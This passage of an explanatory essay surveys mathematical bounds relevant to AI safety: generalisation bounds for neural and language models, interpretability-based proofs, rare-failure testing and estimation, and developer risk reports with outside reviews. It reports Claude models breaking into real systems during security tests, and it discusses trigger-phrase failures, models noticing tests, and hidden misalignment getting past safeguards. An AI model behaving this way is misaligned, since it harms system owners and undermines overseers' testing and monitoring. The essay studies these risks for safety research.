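If the agents share a common prior, running Aaronson's protocol once per goal gives a usable bound. For one person, one AI and five goals, with a failure probability of δ/5 per goal, it takes at most 50,000 messages. The person sends half of them, which would take up to about 70 hours at ten seconds each. The bound grows with the square of the number of goals, because each extra goal adds a conversation and also lowers the failure probability allowed in all the others. For a hundred goals, the limit on the person's time rises to more than three years without a break.

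To reduce D, Nayebi proposes concentrating on the states that matter most for safety and testing those through several rounds of interaction. For two agents, five goals and 1,000 critical states, the term MN²D falls to 20,000 messages. But the agents have to know in advance which states are critical, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. Shared concepts like those in the natural latent theorem might also reduce D by letting the agents treat many states as one. For agents with limited computing power, the bound stays enormous even with a smaller D, because the term with two billion digits doesn't contain D.

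Another option is to ask for agreement only on the best action. Nayebi's framework allows this by making the goal an indicator of whether an action is the best one. Nayebi leaves open whether agreeing on a specific measure of risk would take less communication than agreeing on full expected values.

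## Have any bounds been tight enough to say something about real models?

Most of the bounds so far concern idealised learners and agents. Calculating a bound for a particular trained network requires putting that network's own weights or test results into the formula. The longest line of such work is about generalisation, which is whether a network that does well on its training data will do equally well on new data of the same kind. For years, the theoretical upper bounds on a neural network's error were above 100%.

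### A 16% bound for a small network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Their networks classified images of handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They used m = 55,000 training images, and the best known upper bound on the VC dimension v of even their smallest networks was 26 million. This makes √(v/m) about 22, which as a bound on the error rate would be 2,200%.

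Their bound depends on how much information it takes to describe the trained network, not on how many networks were possible. In the PAC derivation, each of the h candidates gets an equal share, δ/h, of the allowed failure probability. The shares can be unequal if they are fixed before anyone sees the data and add up to at most δ. If a candidate's share halves with each extra bit of its description, a network with a short description gets a tight bound, however many parameters it has.

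Dziugaite and Roy shorten the description by leaving the weights imprecise. Starting from the trained network, they search for the largest random noise that the weights can tolerate, so that only the leading digits of each weight matter. Let P be a broad distribution over weights, centred on the untrained network, and let Q be the distribution of the noisy trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

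KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1).

For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, KL(Q‖P) is 5,144 nats, or about 0.094 nats per training image. The noisy network misclassifies 2.8% of the training images. Its true error is bounded by 16.1%, the largest error rate within a KL divergence of 0.094 nats from that training error.

| Network | Parameters | Information in the weights | Measured test error | Proved bound |
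|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 7,400 bits | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three layers of 600 | 1.2 million | 11,300 bits | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 12,300 bits | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 bits | 50.3% | 135% (vacuous) |

For the last row, Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with coin flips, which a network can only memorise. Memorising 55,000 coin flips takes about 55,000 bits, or one bit per image. If a network does this with no training errors, the formula gives a bound of almost exactly 50%, which is the error rate of guessing.

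The bounds in the first three rows are about five or six times the measured error. The first network's description would have to be shorter than 500 bits for its bound to fall to 5% at the same training error.

A standard statistical bound computed from 10,000 images not used in training is much tighter, only half a percentage point above the measured error. It also applies to the original network, while the 16.1% bound applies to a copy that draws fresh noise for its weights each time it runs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses this reliance on a noisy copy. But testing on held-out data is still the better way to find a network's average error. The bound from training data is more useful for explaining why such large networks generalise at all.

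### Language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, did the same for models that predict text. They use the same log loss as the imitation bounds, here in bits per token. A model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens loses 15.6 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous. With probability at least 1 − δ,

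true loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/2m ),

where m is the number of training documents, P is the weight given to the model in advance, and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible loss. A language model can give a token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, which would make Δ infinite. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. If the guessing has a weight of 10%, Δ is 18.8 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss.

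Suppose a network with 124 million 16-bit weights is trained on eight million documents. The second term of the bound is then 174 bits per token, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing that term to 5 bits requires compressing the whole network to 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes. If the compressed network has a training loss of 7 bits per token, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 12 bits. That is better than guessing, but a loss of 12 bits is equivalent to choosing among 4,096 equally likely tokens, compared with 128 for a loss of 7 bits.

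Compressing a network this much after ordinary training would ruin it, so Lotfi and colleagues trained it in compressed form from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, learns a short list of numbers. A fixed random projection expands the list into simple ("low-rank") changes to the network's random initial weights, and only the list counts towards the description. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters, both on the loss and on how often the model's top prediction is wrong. Without the projection, the second bound was vacuous. Larger models had better bounds because they could be compressed further for the same accuracy.

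Counting documents wastes data, since each one contains many tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead. The dataset that Lotfi and colleagues used has more than nine billion of them. With nine billion in place of eight million in the formula above, the same 5-bit penalty would allow a description of about 225 megabytes. The guarantee also changes, because successive tokens aren't independent. The proof compares each token's loss with its expected value given the text before it. The result therefore covers how well the model would predict a newly sampled next token after passages from its training data, but doesn't directly cover new documents.

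*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) bounds the gap between training loss and test loss for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gets the most from a fixed computing budget. If each parameter stores 4 bits, a description of the model takes 0.2 bits per training token at every size, and the bound doesn't improve with scale. In practice, larger models seem to store less information per parameter, and their loss varies less from one token to the next. The paper proves an inequality that takes advantage of the lower variation, and its bound shrinks as models grow, which few bounds in alignment theory do.

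These bounds limit a model's average prediction loss on text like its training text, but they don't guarantee how it behaves. If a model made the worst possible predictions on one document in a million, its average loss would rise by less than 0.00002 bits. A good predictor also has to predict the lies and threats that people write. Developers usually then train the model with human feedback, which changes its weights, so the original bound doesn't apply to the chatbot that people use.

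### Proofs from understanding the weights

A second approach uses mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such an explanation into proofs about the network's accuracy.

The models were 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, each with a single layer and trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs. Attention, the step that sets how much each input contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

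The network has only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all. That is impossible for larger networks. The shorter proofs check fewer cases and assume the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
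| Check pairs of numbers, assuming the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Same, with two parts of the network also simplified | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Simplify one part crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% (vacuous) |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every simple input that can be built from a given input's numbers with the same maximum and final number, it must also be right on the given input. This lowers the accuracy the proof guarantees by less than five percentage points and makes the proof about four million times shorter.

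Going further loosens the bound, because the proof has to treat related quantities separately. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y + z, where y is between 0 and 1 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is never below −0.1. But a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 and −10.1, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 1 for the second. The mean+diff trick moves the shared −10y into the first part before taking the minimums, which recovers −0.1. To use it, someone has to understand the network well enough to know that the second part depends mostly on y. In the table, this trick doubles the proved accuracy without noticeably increasing the computation required.

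Gross and colleagues compared 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter ones generally gave looser bounds. Among certain proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that the simplified explanation fitted more closely. The bound therefore measures how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it that way. It lists two further papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

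The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The matrix that controls attention in these networks is the product of four others. Its main component is about 620 times larger than the next, so replacing the matrix with that component alone causes little error. But computing the product is the slow step that a short proof has to avoid. If a proof instead simplifies each of the four matrices separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude above the true value, and the accuracy bound is trivial.

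The same thing would happen in a deeper network. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. If each layer could at worst double the error, thirty layers could multiply it by a billion. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network mostly cancel. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of worst-case proofs.

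Computing power alone probably wouldn't solve this. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the formula for the number of steps in the second proof gives about 10²⁰, which large computers can manage. But the proof applies only to one-layer networks of this kind doing this task, and Gross and colleagues leave deeper networks and harder tasks to future work.

### Counting failures that never happen

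A rare disaster barely changes average loss or accuracy, so the simplest way to bound its probability is to test the system many times. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent tests is (1 − p)^m. This is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/m, because ln 20 is about 3. So after m tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/m.

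| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure in m tests raises the limit to about 4.7/m. Tests can run in parallel, so three billion of them may be feasible for short tasks that a computer can check, but not for anything that a person has to judge. Requiring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is not excessive, since a system that handles a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day.

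The rule also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/m.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one test prompt in ten million. Three million tests have a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the rule will put the failure rate below one in a million. That is correct for prompts like those in the tests, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time.

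The coverage coefficient C, from the section on optimisation, generalises this bound. If no input is more than C times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 3C/m. For an attacker who always uses the phrase, C is ten million and the bound is 10, which is vacuous. If an input that occurs in use could never have come up in testing, C is infinite. The same problem arises if a model can tell when someone is testing it, because its behaviour in tests then doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

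Real incidents show how much the choice of cases matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed this could have happened, and found three break-ins. A fourth turned up in transcripts that the scan had overlooked. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

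Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a model would do this in an untested setting.

### Estimating very small probabilities

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has studied how to estimate failure rates too small to measure by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how likely a small language model is to output a particular token next when prompts are drawn from a precisely defined distribution. If the true probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate across n random prompts will nearly always be zero, so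 sampling can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

The paper compares two kinds of method. One is importance sampling, which looks for prompts that produce the rare output, draws them much more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this in the estimate. For example, suppose a model fails when two particular words both appear, and each appears in one prompt in 100,000, independently of the other. If we put each word into a random half of our test prompts, about a quarter of the prompts will cause a failure. Each failure then counts for (10⁻⁵/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the estimate is about a quarter of that, 10⁻¹⁰, which is the true rate. A few hundred prompts are enough to get a good estimate. But if a different pair of words also causes failures and the search never finds it, the estimate will be too low.

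The other method extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Suppose the score of the harmful token is on average 6 points below that of the winning token, and the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful token then wins about once in a billion prompts. This method doesn't require finding any failures, but it is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the standard deviation were 1.2, the harmful token would win about 290 times as often. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

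A follow-up from July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, covers probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Its method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It first finds prompts that push the target token's score above a modest level, then looks among similar prompts for ones that reach a higher level, and so on. The estimate is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so nine stages of 10% each give 10⁻⁹. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 samples per stage would typically give an estimate within about 30% of the true value. That is 9,000 samples in total, compared with the three billion needed for the 3/m rule.

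The paper also proposes a new way to score such estimates. Ordinary squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹, though the first is 10,000 times larger. A useful score should also account for the direction of the error, since an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate wastes auditors' time.

These methods produce estimates with no proved limit on their error. They also need a known distribution of inputs and a failure that software can recognise. Software can check whether the next token is X, but not whether a research project has been sabotaged.

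### What current safety judgments rest on

Developers have none of these guarantees when they decide whether to use their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Like the debate safety case, it is a structured argument, but its claims have verbal likelihoods instead of proved bounds. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed.

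Such claims are hard to combine into a number. If the argument needed all eight main claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, the union bound would allow up to a 40% chance that at least one was false. Some of the claims back each other up, but this helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose hidden misalignment has a probability of 5% and the safeguards would miss it 40% of the time. The risk is 2% if the two failures are independent, but 5% if any model able to hide its misalignment could also get past the safeguards. The *Risk Report* itself lists the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or notice more often that they are being tested.

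METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

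The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

Limited capability was already an important part of the case a year earlier, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It can be a good reason to think a particular model is safe, because a model that can't carry out a long, covert plan won't cause a disaster that requires one, whatever its values are. But the argument gives no bound that carries over to the next model, and developers are working to remove the limits it depends on.

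Those limits may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR had much more access to internal data this time, and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

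Better evidence about the models' aims would reduce the reliance on capability, but that evidence is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has improved the models' behaviour in general or only their scores.
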